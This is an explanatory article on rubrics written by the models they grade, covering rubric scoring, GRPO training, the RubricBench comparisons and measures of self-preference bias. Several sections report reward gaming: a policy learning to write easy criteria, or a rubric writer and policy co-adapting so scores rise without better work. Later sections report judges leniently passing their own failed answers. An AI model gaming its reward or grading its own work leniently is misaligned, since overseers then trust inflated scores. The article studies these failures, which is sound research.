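# Rubrics written by the same model whose outputs they grade

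## What does it mean for a model to write the criteria for its own work?

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Developers use rubrics to evaluate and train large language models. In training, the model produces answers and a judge, usually another language model, marks each one against the rubric. The mark serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Rubrics are used for medical advice, essays, research plans and other work where many answers could be good and no program can determine which are. Sums and code that comes with tests don't need a rubric, because a program can check the result.

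A self-written rubric is one whose criteria were written by the model being graded, a copy of it, or another model of about equal ability. Doctors and other experts can also write the criteria, as can a stronger model than the one in training.

### A worked example

A user might give a model the prompt "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I still eat it? Answer in at most 50 words." Answer A is "No, throw it out. Spores survive cooking, and at room temperature they grow into bacteria that make a toxin reheating will not destroy." Answer B is "Reheat it until it is steaming hot and it should be fine. Next time, put leftover rice in the fridge within an hour." A sensible rubric might have four criteria, weighted by importance.

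| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to eat the rice | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains that reheating does not destroy the toxin | 3 | met | not met |
| Says how to store rice safely next time | 1 | not met | met |
| Stays within 50 words | 1 | met | met |
| **Score** | 10 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The score is the weighted fraction of criteria met. For a rubric with k criteria,

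score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula to train a model on medical and scientific questions. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty.

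If all the criteria had equal weights, answer A would score 0.75 and answer B 0.5, so advice that could make someone ill would get half marks. Gunjal and colleagues give an example rubric for a question about treating a patient's acidosis with sodium bicarbonate. The correct dosing formula and the safe dose each have a weight of 5, while an optional remark on interpreting a blood value has a weight of 2. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better overall than the weighted sum. Other methods allow partial credit or negative weights.

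### Author, judge and policy

The policy, the standard reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, produces the answers. The rubric author writes the criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. *EvoLM* (2026), which presents a training method, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) both define these three roles as separate components.

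An experiment in *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to distinguish writing a rubric from applying it. In the paper's method, a frozen copy of the starting model is both the author of the rubrics and the judge that applies them. The experiment varied the size of one between 4 and 32 billion parameters while holding the other at 8 billion. Changing the judge's size moved the average over eight open-ended benchmarks by only 0.7 points. Shrinking the author to 4 billion parameters lowered the average by 2.8 points, and enlarging it to 32 billion raised it by only 0.5. The small author tended to leave out the specific facts in the source document, so any answer on the right topic could pass. The experiment used one base model and one round of training, but it suggests that a weak author can do more damage than a weak judge.

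Researchers use "self-generated", "self-proposed" and similar labels for at least three different arrangements of these jobs.

In the first arrangement, the model being trained writes the rubric and an outside judge applies it. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a rubric and then an answer in a single output. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a model solve mathematics problems and write criteria for good reasoning on them. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for open-ended questions, which have no correct final answer to check against.

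In the second arrangement, the "self" is the judge. It writes a rubric and uses it to compare answers from other models, so it isn't grading its own work. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges this way. The baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) and checklist methods such as TICK work the same way.

In the third, one model does everything. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li et al., 2026) trains an agent that splits a task into subtasks and hands each to a fresh instance of itself. The parent writes the rubric for the subtask, and another call to the same model grades the result. Models were already scoring their own answers before rubrics were used, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

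| Arrangement | Study | Author | Judge | What the author reads first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes, outside judge applies | Yu and colleagues | the policy | a separately trained verifier | the prompt |
| | Sheng and colleagues | the policy | a separate, frozen verifier | the question and one of the policy's own reasoning traces |
| | Guan and colleagues | the policy | GPT-OSS-120B, frozen | the prompt, eight of the policy's own answers, earlier criteria |
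| Judge writes a rubric for other models' answers | Zhang and colleagues | the judge | the same judge | the prompt |
| | *Support Vector Rubrics* (baseline) | the judge | the same judge | the prompt |
| One model does all three jobs | Lyu and colleagues | the policy | the policy | the subtask, before any attempt at it |
| | Kwan and colleagues | a frozen copy of the starting model | the same frozen copy | the task and a source document that the policy does not get |

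Evidence about one arrangement may not apply to another. A model that writes good criteria for answers from other models may still be lenient with its own. Success with an outside judge is likewise weak evidence about a judge that shares the policy's mistakes. Even the two methods in the third group differ, because an author that shares weights with the policy might learn to write easier criteria, while a frozen author cannot.

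Models that write their own rubrics usually have outside help. Guan and colleagues use a judge with 120 billion parameters to grade policies with 8 or 14 billion. Yu and colleagues base 0.5 of the reward on the model's own rubric, 0.3 on a reference rubric from a dataset, and the rest on format. Sheng and colleagues keep a criterion only if meeting it correlates with getting the final answer right, which requires knowing the right answers. When one of these methods works, the outside help may be part of the reason.

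### Before or after the answers

The last column of the table matters as much as the others because a rubric writer that sees only the prompt cannot tailor its criteria to an existing answer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues had human annotators write reference rubrics without seeing any candidate answers, and Lyu and colleagues freeze each rubric before the attempt begins.

Even a rubric written from the prompt alone is not neutral. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the judge is instructed to outline privately what a strong answer would cover before writing four to seven yes-or-no questions. The rubric therefore starts from the judge's own idea of the answer, and if that idea is wrong, the questions will probably be wrong too. In Yu and colleagues' method, the rubric also influences the answer and serves partly as a plan, because the model can see its rubric while writing.

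A model that reads the answers first can write criteria that pick out real differences between them. If all eight answers about the rice say to throw it out, a criterion that checks for this advice can't distinguish them, so the model can write one about the toxin instead. The drawback is that the criteria may simply describe what the model already tends to do.

Kwan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving a source document to the model that writes the criteria. The policy doesn't get the document and has to find the relevant facts by searching. Both start from the same weights, but the criteria contain information that the policy initially lacks.

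### How scores become training

Most of the training methods here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close relative. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, perhaps eight or sixteen, and the judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Older methods train a second large model to estimate what score to expect on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

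Suppose the policy gives four answers to the rice question, two like A and two like B. The scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy shifts towards answers that recommend throwing the rice away.

Only score differences within the group affect learning. All four answers stay within 50 words, so that criterion adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes it. The advantages would still be +1 and −1 without the criterion. A criterion that every answer meets can raise the average score, but it contributes nothing to learning, and neither does one that every answer fails.

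If all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a different method from SCOPE, explains that the formula becomes zero divided by zero and that standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for problems with checkable answers, discards prompts for which the group's answers are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full.

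A harsh scoring rule can produce equal scores as easily as a lenient one. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a run with an all-or-nothing reward in which only 21 of 6,000 answers scored above zero. Some answers received zero despite normalized rubric scores as high as 0.92. When all six answers in a group received zero, the policy learned nothing from the difference between a nearly complete answer and a bad one.

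### Why use self-written rubrics?

The most ordinary reason to have a model write its own criteria is cost. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) notes that earlier rubric methods for open-ended text relied on people or strong models to write the rubrics or mark the answers, and that both are expensive and sometimes unavailable. Rubrics cost more when writing them requires research. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outside model gathers evidence before writing each rubric, and the model being trained takes over that job as it improves so the developers can stop paying for the outside model.

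The second reason would apply even with unlimited money. Kwan and colleagues argue that supervision from people caps learning at human performance, and that relying on a stronger model requires having one. Whoever is training the strongest model has no stronger one to use. If rubrics are to keep improving that model, it or a model no better will have to write many of them.

A rubric written before training reflects the mistakes the policy made at that time. As the policy improves, it meets the old criteria every time and starts making new mistakes that no criterion covers. Both Guan et al. and Sheng et al. give this as a reason to let the policy write criteria during training, since the model writing the criteria then changes along with the answers.

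### Two worries

A self-written rubric may add no signal. Suppose the model believes that thorough reheating makes old rice safe. It will write answer B, and it may well write a rubric that gives five points for "tells the user to reheat the rice until steaming hot". The mistake then earns a high score, and training reinforces it. *Deep Research as Rubric* describes a version of this problem in its own loop, which it calls "bounded by the model's own reasoning capacity". Zhang and colleagues found that judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate at picking the better of two answers when they used their own rubrics than when they used human-written ones.

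Rubrics from a model no stronger than the policy can still provide some training signal. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rubrics from different writers and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The policy scored 31.9% with rubrics from a model of the same family and size, 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and 35.9% with rubrics from a writer with access to reference answers. It scored 23.9% in a closely similar run where the judge gave a mark out of ten without a rubric. The same-size model's rubrics therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the best-informed writer's did. However, the judge in these runs was GPT-4o-mini, which presumably supplied part of the signal.

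The other worry is that the model learns to write easy criteria. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward encourages this, because the model could raise its score by writing a few trivial requirements. For example, answers A and B to the rice question could both score a perfect 1.0 on a rubric that required only a polite reply, a mention of reheating, some practical advice and at most 50 words.

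How much harm this does depends on how training uses the rubric. If the whole group shares one easy rubric, every output gets the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each output carries its own rubric, as in Yu and colleagues' method, an output with softer criteria can outscore the others in its group without being a better answer, and GRPO will then make soft criteria more likely. Lyu and colleagues worry that when the rubric writer and the policy share weights and learn from the same task reward, they can adapt to each other so that rubric scores rise without the work improving.

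## Do self-written criteria make a judge more accurate?

Judges commonly write their own rubrics, and in some tests this makes them more accurate. Most gain a few points at best and some lose accuracy, while criteria from another source can add more than 20 points. A judge gains no information by writing a rubric from the prompt, because it has already read the prompt and everything else in the rubric comes from the same weights that will produce the verdict.

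The puzzle is easy to write down. Let x be the prompt, a and b the two answers, and z the label recording which answer people preferred. The judge generates its rubric r from x alone, so r depends only on x and on chance in sampling. Then

p(z | x, a, b, r) = p(z | x, a, b)

and a judge that made perfect use of what it knew would reach the same verdict with or without r. The equation still holds if the judge reads both answers before writing the rubric.

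Real judges don't make perfect use of what they know. A rubric might help them do better without adding information, just as working on paper helps people multiply long numbers. It commits the judge to a standard before a fluent answer can shift that standard. It also splits one large decision into small ones. A judge forming an overall impression of the two answers about rice could easily forget the 50-word limit, and a list of requirements makes that less likely. The list may also draw attention away from length and formatting.

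A self-written rubric can't add information, and it can make a judge less accurate by stopping it from using information it already has. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the baseline judge is instructed to use only the criteria in its rubric. If none of them covers safety, a judge following that instruction can't mark an answer down for dangerous advice, even if it notices the danger.

Checklist judging of this kind dates from 2024. That year, *CheckEval* broke evaluation into yes-or-no questions and reported that average agreement between different judge models rose by 0.45. People chose the broad criteria behind its questions. TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues presented at a workshop the same year, had the model write the checklist for each prompt. Its subtitle was "Generated checklists improve LLM evaluation and generation". Testing whether such checklists make verdicts more accurate,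 not just more consistent, requires pairs of answers with trustworthy labels.

### The RubricBench comparison

Zhang and colleagues published RubricBench in March 2026 to measure how much the source of the criteria matters. It has 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, which they took from existing datasets and filtered for difficulty. A pair could qualify in any of three ways. Its prompt could combine several requirements, some of them unstated. For instance, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't ask for that. The worse answer could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Or judge models could have made two or more distinct reasoning errors on the pair.

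Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each judge then compared the answers without a rubric, with its own rubric and with the human one. Nothing else in the set-up changed.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
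| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 11 points below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because so many of the worse answers look better. Its own rubric raised its accuracy by 19 points, but the first 11 only brought it up to chance. The other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. With 1,147 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, although all seven judges improved.

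Human rubrics then added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. The judges could evidently apply good criteria when someone else wrote them.

More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Refining the rubrics over several steps changed either judge's accuracy by at most one point. In contrast, two human criteria picked at random from each list raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. The information argument predicts roughly this result, because further samples from the judge mostly repeat information it already has, while even two human criteria can include something it missed.

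### What the judges leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human lists. The methods recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the human criteria. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list.

The paper calls this second figure a hallucination rate, which seems too strong. One of the methods, OpenRubric, averages 15 criteria per prompt, while the human lists have about five. Even if a generated list covered every human criterion once, two-thirds of it would still count as hallucinated. In a separate rating of how necessary each criterion was, only 17.9% of model-written criteria got the lowest score, compared with 10.1% of human ones. The low recall is more serious, because a judge that applies the list carefully will still miss any requirement left off it, whereas a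 few pointless criteria do little damage if both answers meet them.

One user wants a Java program that translates SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this, define the subset of queries it supports and write code for that subset. The model-written rubric requires the program to handle all the cases, and to use a particular parsing library and design pattern that the user didn't mention. Answer A is a partial converter presented as complete. Answer B explains that full conversion is infeasible and offers code for a limited scope. B is the better answer under the human rubric. The judge faithfully followed the model's rubric and wrongly chose A, because B fails the requirement to be complete.

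The worst results were on safety, which makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs. Judges with their own rubrics chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges with human rubrics. In one case, a user requests a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The model wrote criteria for sensory detail and for following the requested story, so a refusal could score almost nothing.

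The wording of the rubric-writing prompt may partly explain this result. OpenRubric's prompt specifies a checklist of whether the answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" from the user, which a refusal fails almost by definition. With a different prompt, *Support Vector Rubrics* measured about 50% accuracy on the same safety pairs for judges using their own rubrics. This is still no better than guessing, but the judges no longer systematically prefer the unsafe answer.

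### Smaller gains and outright losses

*Support Vector Rubrics* repeated the comparison on RubricBench and found no average gain from having judges write their own rubrics. Five judges averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 56.5% to 64.4%, while Qwen3.5-397B fell from 63.7% to 57.6%.

With its own rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 46.7% in Zhang and colleagues' study but fell from 56.1% to 51.8% in *Support Vector Rubrics*. The two studies' scores differ by 5 points with a rubric and 16 points without one, so most of the disagreement is about how well the judge does unaided. Zhang and colleagues describe their no-rubric condition as a verdict without explicit intermediate reasoning, while *Support Vector Rubrics* asked for thorough reasoning first. If this difference explains the gap, part of the benefit in Zhang and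 colleagues' study came from reasoning before answering, not from the rubric. However, the prompt they print also asks for reasoning, so the cause is unclear.

Self-written rubrics clearly reduced accuracy on more general collections of preference pairs. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, it dropped from 96.1% to 80.7%. Its clearest gain, 2.7 points, was on prompts with precise instructions, where splitting the task into separate checks ought to help.

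Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found larger losses. They had GPT-4o judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Ties may explain part of the fall below 50%, because an answer wins only if its total score is strictly higher, and two decent answers will often both meet every item on a generic rubric.

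Showing the rubric writer eight sample answers first, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 66.8%. But on a large set of human preferences from a public chatbot site, GPT-4o still scored only 64.7% with this change, below its 67.1% without a rubric.

Sample answers from another model add new information, which seems to improve accuracy. The paper's full method repeatedly splits any criterion that more than two of the sample answers meet, until the list distinguishes between the answers. With this method, GPT-4o reached 72.4% on JudgeBench when the sample answers came from Gemini, but only 62.3% when they were its own. That is still higher than its score without a rubric, so a model can benefit from examining its own answers. But the method also discards criteria that favour a much weaker model's answers, and knowing which model is weaker is a small piece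 of outside knowledge.

### Helpful and misleading rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, looked at why the average effect is so small. They trained two judges with 8 billion parameters each and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Their rubric writer reads both answers first, unlike the one in RubricBench. For each pair they measured how far a self-generated rubric shifted the judge's confidence:

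Δ = p(correct answer | pair, rubric) − p(correct answer | pair)

Most values were close to zero. For the judge built on Tulu 3, an open model, harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

The judges might have been ignoring the rubrics. To check, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

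| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated low | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Rated high | 58.5% | 74.7% |

The judges clearly respond to their rubrics. On the same 300 pairs, Qwen3's better rubrics raised accuracy by about 14 points and its worse ones lowered it by about 12. The model can write useful criteria, but it has no signal to identify them. In this experiment GPT-5 provided that signal. It saw both answers and was told to rate each rubric by how well it would guide an evaluator to the right verdict. A high rating therefore partly means that the rubric favours the answer GPT-5 would pick, and Qwen3 couldn't have reached 74.7% alone.

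The researchers also classified 80 of Qwen3's rubrics without knowing which model had written each one. Only 35% were free of errors. About a third relied entirely on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?", 26% included irrelevant criteria, and 21% missed a key constraint.

One of their examples is a request for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. The good rubric directly checks whether the program follows this restriction. The bad one is inconsistent about whether a list of results breaks the restriction, and it includes one criterion that requires such a list and another that forbids it.

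Another example is a cubic equation whose roots are three distinct positive integers. The untrained Tulu model's rubric requires the necessary steps and a correct solution, so the judge still has to solve the problem. A larger Tulu model first works out that the roots are 1, 2 and 4, then writes a rubric that requires distinct positive integers that sum to 7. As with multiplying on paper, writing a rubric is useful when it makes the model do part of the work that judging requires.

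Kawabata and Sugawara use labelled pairs of answers to separate helpful rubrics from misleading ones. The model writes 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 training pairs. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the model favour the preferred answer more strongly than it did without a rubric, and as misleading if it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. The rubric writer learns from the strongest helpful and misleading examples. The judge learns to decide whether a rubric is trustworthy before using it, and judges without one if it isn't.

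Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3 judge's accuracy averaged 74.7% without rubrics, 75.6% with untrained rubrics and 78.5% with the full method. The Tulu judge's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% with untrained rubrics but rose to 58.3% with the full method. Removing the judge's training in rejecting bad rubrics did more harm than removing the writer's training. Both gains depend on preference labels, so they don't contradict the information argument.

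### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

*Support Vector Rubrics* relies on labels more heavily and gets much further. Its argument is that models describe good answers in general, when a judge needs criteria that tell two close answers apart. So it shows a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asks what the first does better. The proposals go into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network then learns which criteria suit which prompts, and every criterion gets a learned weight. The score for answer a against answer b is

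F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(a, b)

where zᵢ is positive if the judge finds a better than b on criterion i, αᵢ(x) is the relevance of that criterion to prompt x, and wᵢ is its overall importance. The judge prefers a if F is positive. Training adjusts α and w so that preferred answers win by a clear margin.

The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. After each round of training, the method picks the pairs of answers that it gets wrong or only narrowly right. For these pairs, a model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, then proposes criteria that would distinguish them from it. After three rounds, the method freezes the bank of criteria. For a new prompt, the judge uses the six criteria with the highest combined relevance and weight, which are chosen before it sees either answer.

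With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human rubrics. The method used no human-written criteria, but it needed about 36,600 human-labeled preference pairs from HelpSteer3. Much of what it learned from them was which criteria matter most. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights cut accuracy to 64.3%, while using only the top one for each prompt still scored 81.5%.

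The result needs some caution, because HelpSteer3 is also one of the datasets behind RubricBench. The researchers removed training examples that shared long strings of text with the test sets, about 5% of the total. This guards against memorizing the test pairs, but the method could still learn the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators and so score better on RubricBench. On the three general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, against 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric. The researchers attribute the small gain to limited room for improvement. That is partly fair, but the method also lost about 11 points on RewardBench 2's safety pairs, so the criteria don't transfer equally well to everything.

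An easier way to give a model outside help is to show it examples of other rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models working from the prompt alone write sensible but generic criteria. Seeing rubrics for similar prompts brought their criteria closer to human ones and helped judges prefer the better answer, though human-written rubrics still worked better.

### How far to trust the gap

Zhang and colleagues chose RubricBench's pairs partly because they mislead models, and applied no matching filter for pairs that mislead people, so the comparison favours human rubrics from the start. This makes the gap of 22 to 28 points an unreliable measure of how badly models write criteria. A gap that large is impossible on the general benchmarks, where GPT-OSS-120B already averages 87% without a rubric.

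The human rubrics and the preference labels may also share a viewpoint. One user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing information and avoid guessing, and the label is consistent with that. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. Plenty of users would be happy with a calculation and a stated assumption. In cases like this, and in some refusals, the judge can learn from the human rubric which convention the labellers follow, which it couldn't reliably work out from the prompt.

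Convention can't explain everything, though. On almost any view, a converter falsely described as handling every SQL query is worse than a partial one described accurately. Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, a drop similar to Gemini's own, from 83% to 54%. The study has no figures for people judging without a rubric, so we don't know whether Gemini's criteria made them less accurate or just failed to help.

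Human rubrics can also produce wrong verdicts. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, only the learned criteria gave the right verdict on about 13% of the pairs, and only the human rubrics did on about another 13%. At least one was right on 96%. In one case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric stressed completeness and so favoured a long reply that covered topics the user hadn't requested, while the learned criteria favoured the short reply that people had preferred. Human criteria gave much more accurate verdicts than the judge's own on these pairs, but they are not the only good criteria.

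### Newer judges

Better models haven't clearly made self-written rubrics more useful. GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model in the *Support Vector Rubrics* comparison, scored 61.1% on RubricBench without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. In October 2026, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of generating rubrics, three of them built on GPT-5.1, with GPT-5 mini applying the criteria. Accuracy on RubricBench ranged from 52% to 60%, even though *Rubricon* counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, which should have made the task easier by excluding near-ties.

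They conclude that current models "cannot properly self-judge their own generated rubrics". Their pipeline therefore tests draft criteria on answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops those that the weaker model meets noticeably more often. On four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, they ranked answers from eight models under both the generated and the expert criteria. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, compared with 0.36 for a single unrefined draft, where 1 would mean identical order.

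Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a slightly different experiment with the most recent judges, a panel of five that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They started from existing rubrics, found the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those criteria without seeing any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard they had set in advance.

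This experiment was about editing rubrics, not writing them from scratch, but it shows why the early results on consistency were weak evidence of accuracy. Judges can agree on a reading of the criteria that people don't share. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the GER-Eval study found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from other models' rubrics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric, without the answer, predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance. This needn't be a bias, since some criteria are harder to meet, but it means that judges given the same criteria could agree partly because of the wording.

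In most of these tests, judges compare answers that other models wrote. The JudgeBench experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to self-grading, because GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, the verdicts and both answers in every pair. Since both answers were its own, a preference for its own work couldn't help it choose between them. Its accuracy fell by about 13 points when it used its self-written rubrics. Llama 3.1 405B, which had written neither answer, fell by 16 points on the same pairs with its own rubrics, so the drop doesn't seem to come from grading one's own work.

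## Does a model's own rubric favour its own answers?

A model can gain from its own rubric in two ways, and researchers have measured only one of them properly.

Self-preference occurs when a judge applies the criteria, so a verdict can be wrong even when the criterion is sound. Suppose a model writes answer B to the rice question and then grades it. It might decide that B meets the criterion "tells the user not to eat the rice" because B mentions proper storage, even though B tells the user to reheat the rice and eat it.

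Authorship bias occurs earlier, when the model chooses the criteria. A model that often ends food advice with a storage tip might give "says how to store rice safely next time" a weight of 5 instead of 1, raising the total weight to 14. Answer B's score then rises from 0.2 to 6/14, or 0.43, and answer A's falls from 0.9 to 9/14, or 0.64. The gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.21, even though every verdict is correct.

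The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a different judge. An impartial judge would fail B on the first criterion but still give it full credit for the storage tip.

### Subtracting real quality

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so any measure of bias has to account for differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge's score and a "gold" judge's score.

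Suppose model A compares its own answer with model B's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the extra credit that A gives its own work. A prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). Averaged over prompts,

DBG = mean of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, this is the share of comparisons that A judges itself to have won minus the share that a panel of other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judges it to have won.

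In one comparison of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Relative to the panel, Qwen underrated its own answers by about 2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the panel's figure, the results would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen. These models are long out of date, but looking only at how often a judge picks its own answers can still mislead in the same way.

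The DBG score relies on a panel that agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs. The same bias also produces a smaller score when one model is much better than the other, because σ flattens out. A bias of b = 0.5 adds 12 points when the answers are equally good, but only 2 points when the quality gap δ is 3.

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also get a high score. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7% on DBG against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that chose at random would give itself 50% of the wins, so if the panel gave it 5%, it would score 45%. The 41.7% may therefore reflect poor judgement more than favouritism. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1%.

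### Criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) starts with criteria that have a known right answer, so it doesn't need a panel. These criteria come from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. The study turned 5,685 tests from 177 of the programming problems into criteria, and for each one the judge had to say whether the code would pass. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and each model judged the answers from all twelve.

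For a judge J and an answering model G, the overestimation rate O(J, G) is the share of G's failed criteria that J wrongly marks as met. The measure of self-preference is

ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over models from other families

A judge that passes 15% of its own failed answers and 10% of failed answers from other model families has a ratio of 1.5. General leniency raises both rates, so it mostly cancels out. The average for other models excludes those in the judge's family, since the judge may favour them too.

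| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges were over 50% more likely to pass a criterion that an answer had failed when the answer was their own. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve were more likely to do this for their own answers, but the difference was statistically clear for only two judges.

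GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria. It therefore rarely overestimated any model, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio. A model that programs well also tends to fail only the hard tests, which any judge might misjudge. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often all twelve judges marked them correctly, then recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, where the data no longer show a clear bias.

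Even a ratio that holds up under this check may not show favouritism in the ordinary sense. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong problem, and it may misread the problem again when it judges the code. Grouping by average difficulty can't remove this repeated error. The inflated score is equally misleading whatever the cause, but the cause matters here because a model that repeats a misunderstanding when judging could also repeat it when writing a rubric.

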